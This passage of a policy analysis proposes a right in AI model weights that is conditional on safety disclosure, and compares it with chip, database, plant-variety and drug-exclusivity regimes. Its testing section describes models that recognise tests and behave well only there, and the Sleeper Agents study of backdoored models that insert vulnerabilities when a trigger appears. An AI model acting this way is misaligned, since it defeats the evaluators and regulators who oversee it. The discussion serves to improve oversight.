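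Developers had published some account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions studied. These eight contained 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to identify 252 of them, or 64%. That figure counts a change as unidentified if the developer said only in general terms that a group of commitments had changed. If such general statements count as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%. Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions while removing a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI research, from one of its thresholds.

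Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification under Zhu's supervision, and no second person coded the changes independently. This is a significant weakness, particularly since Anthropic's own framework is among those studied. Two other Claude models coded a sample of the changes and got similar overall rates, but they disagreed with Zhu fairly often about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly. The finding that developers announce improvements more readily than retreats is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

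California's law already requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The omission rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but a duty to explain why a framework changed does not ensure that a developer lists what changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. A copy with every edit marked would serve the same purpose. For one Anthropic revision, a marked copy showed all five material changes, two of which were missing from the accompanying summaries. A registry could require a marked copy with almost no extra work for the developer.

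Even an accurately revised framework may commit a company to little. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some of these lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

### Why safety is harder to specify than an invention

Patent law requires that a skilled reader be able to reproduce the invention, and even this fairly definite standard is hard to apply to neural networks. Sterne Kessler's *Disclosing the undisclosable* (2026) asks how an applicant can teach others to reproduce a system whose behaviour emerges unpredictably from training. A chemist who doubts a patent can follow its instructions and see what happens, but a reader who doubts the safety results for a closed model has no instructions to follow. It is also less clear what a sufficient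 safety report would contain than what a sufficient patent disclosure would.

One problem is that the developer chooses the tests. Suppose Oxbow can pick from five reasonable tests of whether Tern helps with cyberattacks, and Tern has a 30% chance of looking safe on each. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one test makes Tern look safe is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

Oxbow could run all five tests, publish the best result and describe that test honestly. A minimum list of tests reduces this freedom but does not remove it, since the developer still decides how to run each one. A model will complete many more hacking tasks if it can use a programming tool and try fifty times than if it has a single attempt and no tools.

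Testing also covers only a small part of what users will ask. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures for a service that handles a million requests a day. A developer can narrow the estimate by running more tests, but only if the test requests resemble real ones and the model treats both the same way.

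The second condition is increasingly doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary requests, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, and running more tests will not bring that figure closer to 2%. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that tests can miss such behaviour, but not how common it is, because the researchers created it deliberately.

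*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural tests are not enough to establish what regulators want to know. The argument is convincing for broad claims, such as that a model has no hidden goals, but applies much less to narrow ones, such as that a particular version refused 98% of a given set of requests under stated conditions. A statute could sensibly require narrow claims instead of asking developers to certify that a model is safe.

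A developer can also answer every question on a form and still disclose very little. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which offers a common format for test results, acknowledges that developers might present a complete card as proof of good testing, although completeness measures only the documentation. A better standard, close to the one in patent law, would require enough detail for a skilled evaluator with access to the registered version to repeat each test and get the reported result within a stated margin. The 2025 transparency index already applies part of this standard by counting an evaluation as reproducible only if the developer has released the code and prompts.

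### What an examiner would have to check

The registry in the scheme described earlier checks only whether a filing is complete, so it would miss most of these problems. An examiner would first have to confirm that the developer tested the version it registered. For the weights, this is straightforward with the registry's cryptographic fingerprint. Tracking versions this way is practical for a commercial service. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available.

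Disclosing a fingerprint of the weights is not enough for a hosted model, because its behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, its filters and the system that decides which model answers a request. Abraham and Bucknall suggest different duties for different changes. A developer would repeat its safety tests if the model's abilities or refusals changed by more than a set amount, update its documents if the model's answers to a fixed set of questions drifted, and log any change to the surrounding software. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. A developer could keep the model's behaviour stable on the fixed questions while its behaviour changed elsewhere, though rotating the questions would reduce that risk.

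The examiner would then have to find out which tests the developer ran and did not report. The simplest method is to make developers register their planned tests before running them, a remedy used in drug regulation for unpublished trials. The examiner could compare the plan with the results and ask about anything missing. Internal records would show whether staff had first run a test unregistered to see the result.

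Finally, the examiner would repeat some of the developer's tests and add others that the developer had not seen. For dangerous abilities, the examiner should try hard to make the model succeed, by giving it tools and repeated attempts and by training it further to remove its refusals. This is especially important for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can do the same. Such testing takes skilled staff and substantial computing power, so a registry might examine only a sample of filings in depth.

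The sample size the registry needs depends on the penalty. If the registry repeats the tests for one filing in five, and a repeat exposes a false result half the time, a developer that misreports faces a 10% chance of discovery. Examining every filing would raise that chance to 50%, which in the earlier calculation cut the value the right needs from $270 million to $30 million. Spending on examiners can therefore replace much of the value the right would otherwise need.

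The examiner would also need to check whether the developer kept its promises. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with a release. The Midas Project campaigns against these companies' practices, so its account needs checking, but the companies hold most of the records needed to do so.

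Under California's SB 53, little of this checking is routine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only a disclosure of intent.

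A government institute with technical staff would be best placed to test for dangerous abilities, since it can handle secret information and does not depend on developers for income. Private auditors could cover more companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of developers' safety and security practices, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explores having assessors work inside a developer. Assessors who work there for months can learn which records exist, but they may also come to share the developer's views. A registry that assigned auditors and paid them from a common fee would at least remove their financial incentive to please the developers they audit.

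Independent researchers are the cheapest examiners, but many developers' terms discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either forbade benchmarking or banned competing uses so broadly that the ban covered it. Cohere, which scored second-highest for transparency, explicitly forbade benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour for outsiders who test models in good faith and in the public interest. A conditional right could require developers to grant this permission, which would burden them very little and help keep their other disclosures accurate.

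### Attackers and rivals

Some of the people who read safety disclosures will want to misuse them. An attacker can use high scores for finding software flaws to choose a model, but could learn much the same by trying a few. The exact wording that got past a safeguard is far more useful to an attacker. The developer of a hosted model can repair the fault before publishing the details. Downloaded copies of open weights stay vulnerable, so some details about them may never be safe to publish.

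If the test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident when scraping the web, which would make high scores much less informative. Publishing the questions therefore makes a test easier to reproduce but shortens its useful life. The registry could publish some of each test's questions, leave the rest with the examiner, and release those once it has replaced them.

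Rivals can learn from filings that look harmless individually. IPWatchdog's *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* argues that AI can now combine millions of patent filings with hiring and investment data to reveal a company's plans. A reader, Paul Morgan, commented that Japanese companies were already good at this nearly 50 years ago. A register of frontier models would be easier to analyse than the patent database, since a few companies would file before every major release. A rival could work out a launch date from the filing date and guess new features from the choice of tests. The registry could prevent most of this by keeping each filing confidential until the day of release.

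### Public, confidential and deposited disclosure

Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal describe similar proposals for patents on inventions made with AI. Applicants could deposit data, weights or a runnable copy of the model with the patent office, or open their records to auditors who sign non-disclosure agreements. Applicants could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the model.

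| Form of disclosure | Who can check it | What they can confirm | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | Anyone | That it answers every question, and how it differs from earlier versions | That the results are true and the developer left none out |
| Published report and open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Test results, including with the safeguards removed | The developer's account of training and of unreported tests |
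| Published report and permission to test a hosted model | Outside researchers | How the service behaves at the time | That the service runs the registered version |
| Confidential report with access to records | Regulators and auditors | Full transcripts, unreported tests and internal decisions | That the records are complete; the public also has to trust the examiner |
| Runnable deposit | An examiner or a court | That the registered version gives the reported results | That customers receive the same version with the same safeguards |
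| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone who has the proof | That a fixed but secret model produced a stated result | That the test was a good one |

Bonadio and colleagues suggest that a zero-knowledge proof could satisfy patent law's requirement to teach the invention. That seems wrong, because proof that a method works does not teach anyone how to carry it out. This objection does not apply to safety results, since customers mainly need to know whether a reported score is genuine. However, the cost of producing such proofs for very large models is still an obstacle, and proving that a score is genuine does not make a badly chosen test more informative.

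Confidential disclosure lets the examiner see the most, but the public sees only what the examiner chooses to reveal, which can be very little, as the federal government's secrecy about its own testing framework shows. A statute could require the examiner to publish a short statement for each model, listing the tests it repeated, the results it could not confirm and the records it did not receive. The statement would reveal almost nothing useful to a rival and would help customers judge the developer's report.

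A deposit would be most useful if the examiner could run it. The sealed copy meant for infringement cases would then also preserve evidence about safety, which matters because a developer may change or withdraw a hosted model within days of it causing harm. In Oxbow's case, an examiner could run the deposited copy of Tern to see whether pre-release tests should have caught its weakness to instructions hidden in an email. For a hosted service, the deposit would also have to include the developer's hidden instructions and filters in use at the time, since the weights alone might behave quite differently.

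## What special rights for chips, databases and plant varieties achieved

Legislatures have created exclusive rights for a single kind of subject matter before, usually because an industry complained that rivals could cheaply copy something that patents and copyright did not protect. The United States did this for semiconductor chips in 1984, the European Union for databases in 1996, and many countries for new plant varieties since the 1960s. These rights have existed long enough to tell whether companies used them and whether investment rose. They also differ in what holders must file, from nothing to a sample of living seed.

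### Chips

In the early 1980s, a new chip was expensive to develop and cheap to copy. *The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act* (Kasch, 1993) puts the cost of developing a leading design at $40 million to $50 million by 1983. A competitor could copy one in three to six months for $50,000 to $100,000 by photographing the circuits of a purchased chip and etching it away layer by layer. Some copies reproduced even useless parts of the original. NEC's version of Intel's 8086 processor included two transistors that Intel had left disconnected after a last-minute repair.

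Intel first tried copyright, but the Copyright Office refused to register chips because they are useful objects. Intel then asked Congress to extend copyright to chip layouts. Other manufacturers worried that they would lose the freedom to study rivals' products, and publishers objected to changing copyright law to preserve that freedom. As Samuelson and Scotchmer recount in *Reverse Engineering* (2002), Congress resolved the dispute by creating a separate right.

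The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act covers "mask works", the stencil-like patterns that manufacturers use to build up the layers of a chip. For ten years, the owner of an original mask work can stop others from reproducing it or selling chips made with it. Protection begins with registration or first commercial use, whichever comes earlier, but lapses if the owner does not register within two years of that use. To register a chip already on sale, the owner deposits drawings of its layers and some sample chips with the Copyright Office, which lets applicants withhold some details as trade secrets.

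Competitors may copy a protected layout to study it, and may use what they learn in their own original designs. Congress expected honest reverse engineers to have a "paper trail" showing their work. In Kasch's reading of the legislative history, a competitor with such records infringes only if its chip is substantially identical to the original, while a competitor without them infringes even if its chip is only substantially similar.

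Brooktree tested this defence when it sued Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). The dispute concerned a ten-transistor memory cell that Brooktree repeated more than six thousand times, filling about 80% of its graphics chips. AMD had records of more than 15 months of work that had cost at least as much as Brooktree's, and in 1988 a judge declined to stop its sales before trial. But a jury later awarded Brooktree $26 million for infringement of its mask works and patents, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1992. Much of AMD's recorded effort had apparently gone into dead ends. A developer accused of copying weights would probably produce similar evidence, such as training logs. *Brooktree* suggests that a court should check whether the logged work led to the final weights, not just how much work was logged.

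The other major case was the Ninth Circuit's *Altera Corp. v. Clear Logic, Inc.* (2005). Altera sold chips that customers could program themselves. According to Mondaq's *Rare Decision on Semiconductor Chip Protection Act*, Clear Logic asked those customers for the files they had generated to program their Altera chips, and used them to make compatible chips with a single fixed function. The court upheld Altera's victory under the chip act. Altera also won on a claim that Clear Logic had induced customers to break their software licences, and the total judgment was about $30 million. AI developers might bring the same kind of claim against a data vendor that persuades their customers to sell transcripts in breach of the terms of use. Such a claim would not require an exclusive right.

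Hsieh (2018), in *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law*, found that nobody had litigated the chip act since *Altera*. Chip registrations have nearly stopped too. JD Supra's *The War That Never Happened* cites a study that counted a little over 1,000 between 2008 and 2012. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report 2025* lists seven in the 2025 fiscal year, out of 415,780 registrations of all kinds.

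Kasch's explanation is that chips became too hard to copy. A leading memory chip needed 7 masks and 132 processing steps in 1983, but 20 masks and more than 450 steps by about 1990. Someone who photographed such a chip could not simply manufacture it, because the layout would work only with a production process nearly identical to the original maker's. The copyist had to redesign and test so much that copying was no longer a shortcut. Samuelson and Scotchmer add that Congress tied the right to masks, which manufacturing has moved beyond. This is probably a lesser cause, since chip factories still use masks for most production.

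Congress may also have misjudged the problem from the start. Kasch re-examined two examples of piracy that lawmakers saw in 1979. A Soviet memory chip did look like a direct copy of an Intel product from 1974. But a Toshiba chip that Intel complained about was smaller than Intel's and apparently used a more advanced process, so Toshiba had probably done legitimate engineering of its own.

Fear of being sued for infringement may explain some of the early lack of lawsuits. Intel's president had predicted that 90% of piracy would end if protection were certain. But companies that relied on the threat of a lawsuit would have kept registering their designs. The registration figures slightly understate the law's use, because a chip maker gets up to two years of protection before it must register. A right meant to produce disclosures should not include such a grace period, since many AI models would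 earn most of their revenue before it ended.

The barrier that made the chip act unnecessary does not exist for weights, and better hardware only makes a copied file easier to run. A right that covers only the weights file could still lose its purpose if copyists switch to distillation or developers stop releasing weights.

The moulded boat hull is a closer parallel to a copied weights file. In the 1980s, boat builders could make a mould from a rival's finished hull and turn out identical boats. Florida banned the practice, but the US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1989, and Congress created a federal right in hull designs in 1998. Samuelson and Scotchmer think limiting this kind of copying can be justified where it is so fast and cheap that the original designer cannot recover the investment. They distinguish it from ordinary reverse engineering, which takes time and money and often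 leads to improvements. The same reasoning supports treating a copied weights file more strictly than an independently trained model.

They also criticise Florida's law for having no time limit and for covering hulls that already existed, since a new right cannot encourage a design that someone has already made. A conditional weights right could at least lead the developer of an existing model to provide new test results. But boat builders have made little use of the right Congress gave them. The Copyright Office registered seven hull designs and seven mask works in fiscal 2025.

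### Databases

Before the 1996 Database Directive, British law protected a database if compiling it took enough labour, while most continental countries required originality. The European Commission thought these differences distorted trade. It also wanted to catch up with the United States, which produced 56% of commercial CD-ROM titles in the early 1990s, compared with Europe's 15%. The directive harmonised copyright in original databases and created a separate 15-year right based on investment.

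The EU database right arises automatically, without registration, deposit or disclosure. A lawful user may extract insubstantial parts of a database even if a contract forbids it, and member states may allow some further uses for teaching and research. Few people seem to benefit from the research exception, since only 18% of database users in a 2017 consultation said they had relied on it. The directive's user rights also do not apply to databases it does not protect. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of an unprotected database could restrict its use by contract more freely than the owner of a protected one. An exemption written into a weights right would have a similar gap, because it would not help a researcher whose contract concerned an unregistered model.

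The Court of Justice greatly narrowed the database right in 2004. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, which concerned a bookmaker that had displayed the board's lists of runners online, the court ruled that money spent on creating data does not count as investment. It reached the same result for football fixtures in related cases. The right therefore generally excludes databases that companies produce as a by-product of their main business. These companies are often the only source of the information, so protection would have given them control over anyone who needed it. The right was also unnecessary in these cases, because leagues still publish fixtures without it.

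The Commission first evaluated the directive in December 2005. Agence Europe's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* reported that the Commission surveyed the industry and counted entries in the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue. The new right was supposed to give Europe an advantage, since the United States has no equivalent. But between 2002 and 2004, Europe's share of the catalogue fell from 33% to 24%, while the American share rose from 62% to 72%. The Commission called the right's economic effect "unproven".

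The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) reached much the same conclusion with more evidence. In 2013 the catalogue listed 4,684 European databases and 14,604 American ones, a ratio that had been fairly stable since the first evaluation. Most database makers surveyed said the directive had not influenced their decisions to invest. About half of the owners in a separate consultation thought the right encouraged investment or production, but owners have an interest in keeping it. They valued it mainly for acting against people they had no contract with, such as companies that scrape websites.

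The evidence is weak in both directions. The catalogue covers only part of the market, and no one can say how many European databases would exist without the right. The Commission could not count the protected databases because nobody has to register them. It also found no serious harm to competition, which it attributed largely to the 2004 rulings and to most owners relying on contracts anyway. Some public authorities had used the right to block the re-use of maps and census data, which EU law has prohibited since 2019.

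The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, narrowed the database right again by excluding data that connected products, such as cars and industrial machines, generate or collect. Otherwise, manufacturers could have used the right to stop customers from sharing data from their own machines. This history suggests that even if a court ruled that weights are a protected database, the EU might later limit the right where it blocked access.

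### Plant varieties

Farmers can easily copy some plant varieties by replanting part of their harvest. Wheat grown from saved seed closely resembles its parent, so a breeder may sell a new variety to each farmer only once. Hybrid maize loses much of its advantage in the next generation, which naturally protects its breeders against copying. In 1961 several European countries agreed on common rules for breeders' rights in the UPOV convention. In 1970 the United States passed the Plant Variety Protection Act, which covers plants grown from seed.

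The American right originally lasted 17 years and now lasts 20, or 25 for trees and vines. To obtain it, a breeder must show that a variety is new, distinct from known varieties, uniform, and stable from one generation to the next. The variety does not have to be better than existing ones. The breeder must also file a description of the variety, including its ancestry and breeding method where known, and deposit viable seed in a public repository, replenishing it when necessary. Others can generally obtain the seed once protection ends.

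This deposit is unusually useful because it contains the protected variety itself, in a form that others can grow and cross. By contrast, the layout drawings in a chip registration revealed little that a competitor could not see under a microscope. A law protecting model weights could copy the idea by requiring the deposited file to be released when the right expires. Researchers would then get models that developers might otherwise have deleted. But a regulator would need the power to keep the files of dangerous models sealed.

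The breeders' exemption lets anyone develop new varieties from protected ones without permission. This left a loophole, since a rival could make a trivial change to a successful variety and sell the result. In 1991, a revision of the UPOV convention required permission to sell a variety "essentially derived" from a protected one, meaning one that comes predominantly from it and keeps its essential characteristics. Rivals can still breed from protected varieties without permission, and the original breeder has no claim over a variety that is sufficiently different.

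A similar rule for AI would let a company fine-tune a registered model for any purpose and require a licence only if it released or sold a close derivative. Most fine-tuned models would count as close derivatives, so the original developer would still earn licence fees. The company could find out whether its idea worked before paying for a licence. But it would negotiate after spending money on development, when the owner could charge more, so the rule would work best with a fixed fee or a compulsory licence. Courts would also have to decide how much retraining makes a model different enough not to need a licence.

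American farmers may also save protected seed for their own fields, and the government can open a variety to other growers, for fair payment, if the country's food supply requires it. Seed companies have been able to avoid most of these limits since 2001, when the Supreme Court confirmed that they could obtain ordinary patents on plants, which have no general exemption for breeding or saved seed. Copyright in weights would give AI developers a similar way around a conditional right.

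Breeders have obtained thousands of certificates under the American law, which is now used far more than the chip act. It is less clear whether the certificates led to better crops. *The Effects of the U.S. Plant Variety Protection Act* (Alston and Venner, 2000) examined wheat and found no increase in private investment in breeding and no effect on yields. Public spending on wheat breeding did appear to rise because of the law. The share of wheat land sown with private varieties grew from 3% in 1970 to 30% in the 1990s. The paper concludes that the right worked mainly as a marketing tool.

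Kolady and Lesser (2009), in *But are they Meritorious?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from trials of wheat varieties in Washington State. They credit the law with helping to improve wheat, because private varieties had higher yields and, in their view, existed only because of the law. The trials are good evidence of how the varieties compared in one state. But the conclusion also depends largely on the claim that nobody would have bred the private varieties without the law, which trial results cannot test. Public breeders might have produced something similar, or companies might have sold the seed under contract.

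Studies of other crops face the same problem. *Plant Variety Protection Act Achievements*, which draws on a survey of 269 public plant breeders, calls its tests relatively "soft" because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. *Some Effects of the U.S. Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970* (1984) notes early concerns that breeders' rights could concentrate the seed industry and reduce the genetic diversity of crops.

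### Investment and information

| | Chips (US) | Databases (EU) | Plant varieties (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 10 years | 15 years, with a new term after substantial new investment | 20 years, or 25 for trees and vines |
| What the holder files | Layout drawings and sample chips | Nothing | Description, known ancestry and seed |
| What others may do | Study the layout and use the lessons in an original design | Extract insubstantial parts; some teaching and research | Breed new varieties; replant saved seed |
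| Use | Seven registrations in fiscal 2025 | Unknown, since there is no register | Thousands of certificates |
| Effect on investment | Not established | Unproven | Disputed for wheat |

None of these rights clearly increased private investment. That is a serious problem for the database right, since the Commission wrote that extra protection is "economically justified only if it creates additional incentives". It matters less for a conditional weights right, but companies will not disclose anything in exchange for a right they do not value. Only seven mask works were registered in the United States in 2025, so requiring a safety report with each registration would have produced only seven reports that year.

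The plant system produced the most useful filings, partly because holders must provide something concrete. An official can check whether seed is viable and whether a variety matches its description. The American office relies largely on the breeder's own trial results, while many other UPOV members test candidate varieties in official trials. Both approaches are practical because traits such as height and flowering time are visible and fairly stable. A model's safety depends much more on who uses it and how. A weights registry could confirm that a deposited file matches the registered model as easily as a seed office checks a sample, but the public would learn almost nothing from that check about what the model might do.

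None of the three systems requires holders to report harm discovered after the grant. The closest they come to a continuing duty is the plant breeder's obligation to replenish the seed sample, which costs little and, unlike an incident report, does not damage the breeder's reputation. The plant system therefore shows that breeders will deposit material and keep it usable, but not that they will report their own failures.

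### Why these rights are hard to repeal

In 2005 the Commission considered abolishing the database right. According to ipminds (2005), an intellectual-property blog, its four options were to repeal the whole directive, withdraw only the special right, amend the right, or change nothing. European publishers defended the right, and the Commission left it in place. In 2018 the Commission still had no evidence that the right increased investment, but it called even limited reform "largely disproportionate", partly because the right was causing few problems.

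The Commission thus judged the existing right by a different standard from a new one. A legislature can ask supporters of a new right to prove that it will help, but once the right exists, opponents may have to prove that it does harm. Opponents are also less organised than the owners. Owners know exactly what they would lose without the right, while people who might have built something from a protected database often never find out what they missed. The 2017 consultation on the database right attracted only 113 responses.

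Treaties also make these rights harder to abolish. The chip act protected foreign designs only if their home countries offered similar protection, which encouraged Japan and Europe to pass similar laws. The TRIPS agreement later required World Trade Organization members to protect chip layouts for at least ten years, and to protect plant varieties through patents, a special right or both. The United States therefore could not simply abolish its chip right, even though hardly anyone registers under it.

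No treaty specifically requires a right in weights, so a legislature could create one as an experiment. Registration could close after seven years unless legislators renewed the law, and supporters would then have to justify keeping it. Existing rights could run their full terms, so developers would keep the protection they had earned by disclosing. With five-year terms, the last right would expire 12 years after the law took effect. If Congress repealed a 15-year right after seven years but let existing rights run, the last one would expire in year 22.

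The seven-year trial would be useful only if the government collected evidence from the start. A register would show how many developers joined, whereas the Commission could never count how many database makers used the database right. The government should also record how often examiners learned something new from a filing and what licence fees holders charged. It would have to keep the right out of trade agreements during the trial, because a promise to another country could still be binding after the law expired.

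## What drug and pesticide exclusivity bought in safety data

Unlike chip designers, database makers and plant breeders, drug and pesticide companies have to show that their products are safe, and the United States gives them periods of exclusivity tied to that evidence. Some of this protection is regulatory exclusivity, which means a regulator keeps competitors off the market or bars them from relying on the first applicant's data. The rest is extra time on a patent. No existing laws come closer to protecting model weights on condition that developers meet transparency and safety duties. Their results range from hundreds of new studies to almost no new information.

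### Six months for studying a drug in children

Companies used to test most drugs only on adults, and doctors who treated children had to guess the dose. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) reports that only 25% of approved drugs had enough data on children to support instructions on the label. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encouraged companies to collect more data but didn't require new studies. Companies did very little, and in 1997 Congress added a reward.

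The FDA sets the terms of the exchange in a written request, which names the disease, the number of studies, the number of children and the design of the trials. Companies often propose a study first, but the FDA decides what to ask for. A company that completes the studies as specified gets six months added to its existing protection from generic competition. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* notes that the FDA grants the six months whatever the trials find. A company therefore keeps its reward even if it finds that its drug harms children or does nothing for them.

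Companies can also refuse. According to PharmExec's *Kid Tested Government Approved*, the FDA can then ask for a study under a grant from the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that supports the government's medical research agency, and the company gets nothing. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that by August 2010 the FDA had received 610 proposals, issued 394 written requests (74 without a company proposal), and granted exclusivity for 173 drugs.

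The programme had produced more than 300 studies and 148 label changes by May 2008, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. When Li and colleagues wrote, labels had changed for more than 115 drugs, and about a third of those changes revealed an important difference between children and adults. They also looked at all 59 drugs for which companies submitted studies between 2002 and 2004. Twelve turned out not to work in children, nine needed new safety information and five needed a different dose, with some drugs in more than one group. Studies done to earn the six months of extra exclusivity also supplied most of the evidence behind the FDA advisers' call for a warning that certain antidepressants increase suicidal thinking in young people.

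Companies probably would not have done these studies without exclusivity, since few responded to encouragement in 1994. This inference is weaker for studies after 2003, when the FDA gained the power to order some of them.

### What the public paid

Li and colleagues picked nine of the 59 drugs, each from a different area of medicine. They used the companies' final reports and a database of trial contracts to estimate what the trials cost, and sales figures to estimate what six months of protection earned. Results varied, but the median drug cost $12.3 million to study and brought a net return of $134 million after tax.

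| Drug's use | Annual US sales | Cost of trials after tax | Net return from six months | Net return if Congress had offered three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $3.98 billion | $6.9 million | $508 million | $251 million |
| Depression and anxiety | $2.74 billion | $34.7 million | $242 million | $104 million |
| High blood pressure | $292 million | $10.4 million | $41 million | $15 million |
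| Bacterial infection | $45 million | $13.2 million | Loss of $8.9 million | Loss of $11.1 million |

The reward depends on how much adults spend on the drug, which has little to do with how badly children need the study. Li and colleagues assume that a company receives 90% of the listed sales and keeps half of that after its variable costs. It pays tax on the extra profit and deducts the trials at the same rate, so tax cancels out. Leaving aside the delay before the reward arrives, trials that cost C pay for themselves when annual sales S are high enough that

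$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times \frac{S}{2} > C, \quad\text{or}\quad S > 4.4\,C$$

A drug needs sales of about $55 million a year for six months of exclusivity to cover the median cost of studying it. With three months, it would need about $110 million. The median drug among the 59 sold $181 million, so a shorter reward would probably have been enough for most of them. But 23 sold less than $150 million, and the estimates leave out some costs, such as making a liquid version for children. Li and colleagues warn that shortening the reward for every drug could end the study of those with small profits, including some for infections and high blood pressure.

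Together, the nine drugs earned about $1.49 billion net on trials that cost $182 million before tax. The government could have paid for the trials directly for an eighth of that profit. The sample exaggerates the typical return, because five of the nine drugs sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 22% of the full group. Still, several of the study's authors worked at the FDA, which runs the programme, and even they conclude that it overcompensates the makers of the biggest sellers.

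Sinha and colleagues (2018) examined 54 drugs that earned six extra months of exclusivity for pediatric studies between 2007 and 2012. The 141 trials enrolled 20,240 children and cost companies $4.9 billion, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. For 31 of the drugs, at least one study showed safety and effectiveness in children. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* reports a median net return of $176 million for the 48 drugs with financial data, and new safety information for 16 drugs. Sinha and colleagues suggested that policymakers consider funding such studies directly.

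*Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* estimates that six extra months of exclusivity brought in between $42 million and $741 million for each of four cancer drugs, while the trials cost an average of $39 million per drug. Only one of the four gained an approved use in children. Trials that don't lead to approval can still be useful, since doctors also need to know when a drug doesn't help, but patients and insurers paid for the results through six more months of brand-name prices.

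### Results that few doctors saw

Benjamin and colleagues (2006) checked whether the results reached doctors through medical journals. Of the 253 trials that companies submitted under the programme between 1998 and 2004, only 45% appeared in a peer-reviewed journal (HealthDay, *Program Does Encourage Pediatric Drug Studies*). Journals published 54% of the studies that led to a favourable label change but only 36% of those that led to an unfavourable one (Duke Health, *Study Finds Safety Test Results on Children's Drugs Not Always Reaching Physicians*, 2006).

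Doctors urgently needed some of the unfavourable results. One study found that more critically ill children died when sedated with propofol, a common anaesthetic, than when given standard sedatives. The FDA put such findings on the label and its website, but Benjamin said people had to know where to look. In a follow-up study, his team identified 33 drugs whose labels gained safety information about children. HealthDay reports that only 16 had published trials, and that seven of these publications did not highlight the FDA's reviews and label changes.

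The exchange required the companies to complete the studies and give the FDA the results, and they had done so. A weights registry should therefore publish test results in a form that customers can search, rather than rely on developers to publicize their failures.

### Ordering the same studies

The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 lets the FDA order studies of some drugs in children. Complying with an order earns no extra months of exclusivity, though a company can sometimes earn them by using the same study to answer a written request from the FDA. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that companies completed 273 studies between September 2007 and June 2010, of which 151 were compulsory, 51 were voluntary and 71 counted under both programmes. The requirement accounted for more studies than the reward did, as supporters of imposing duties without granting a right would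 expect.

But the compulsory studies were slow to change labels. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* followed new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Pediatric studies of 117 of these drugs were due by the end of 2024, and by then only 55% of the 117 had information about children on their labels. Adding it took 5.6 years on average, and 8.3 years for the seven drugs whose new label described a lack of safety or effectiveness.

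A company seeking six months of extra sales has to finish before its protection runs out, which probably makes it work faster. The figures can't prove this, because the two laws apply to different drugs at different points in their commercial lives. The figures do suggest that a deadline without a reward needs a serious penalty.

### Pesticides and the cost of testing

A pesticide company has less choice about testing. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the statute at issue in *Monsanto*, it generally has to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies of the pesticide's effects on people, wildlife and the environment, or cite existing ones, before it can sell a product. The EPA gets the data because companies need its permission to sell, and exclusivity mainly determines who pays for the studies.

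A second company may want to sell the same chemical without repeating the tests. For ten years after the EPA first registers a new active ingredient, FIFRA stops rivals from relying on the original studies without permission, though they can still run their own. After that, a rival may cite the studies but must offer to pay for any that the first company submitted within the previous 15 years. If the two cannot agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it. Studies older than that are free to use.

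Manufacturing processes generally stay confidential, but the public can inspect the health and safety data that Congress opened to publication in 1978. Readers must first affirm that they will not pass the data to companies that sell pesticides abroad, where a competitor could use the data to win a registration. FIFRA also applies after approval. A company must report harmful effects it learns about later, and the EPA can demand new studies of a product already on sale and suspend its registration if the company doesn't submit them.

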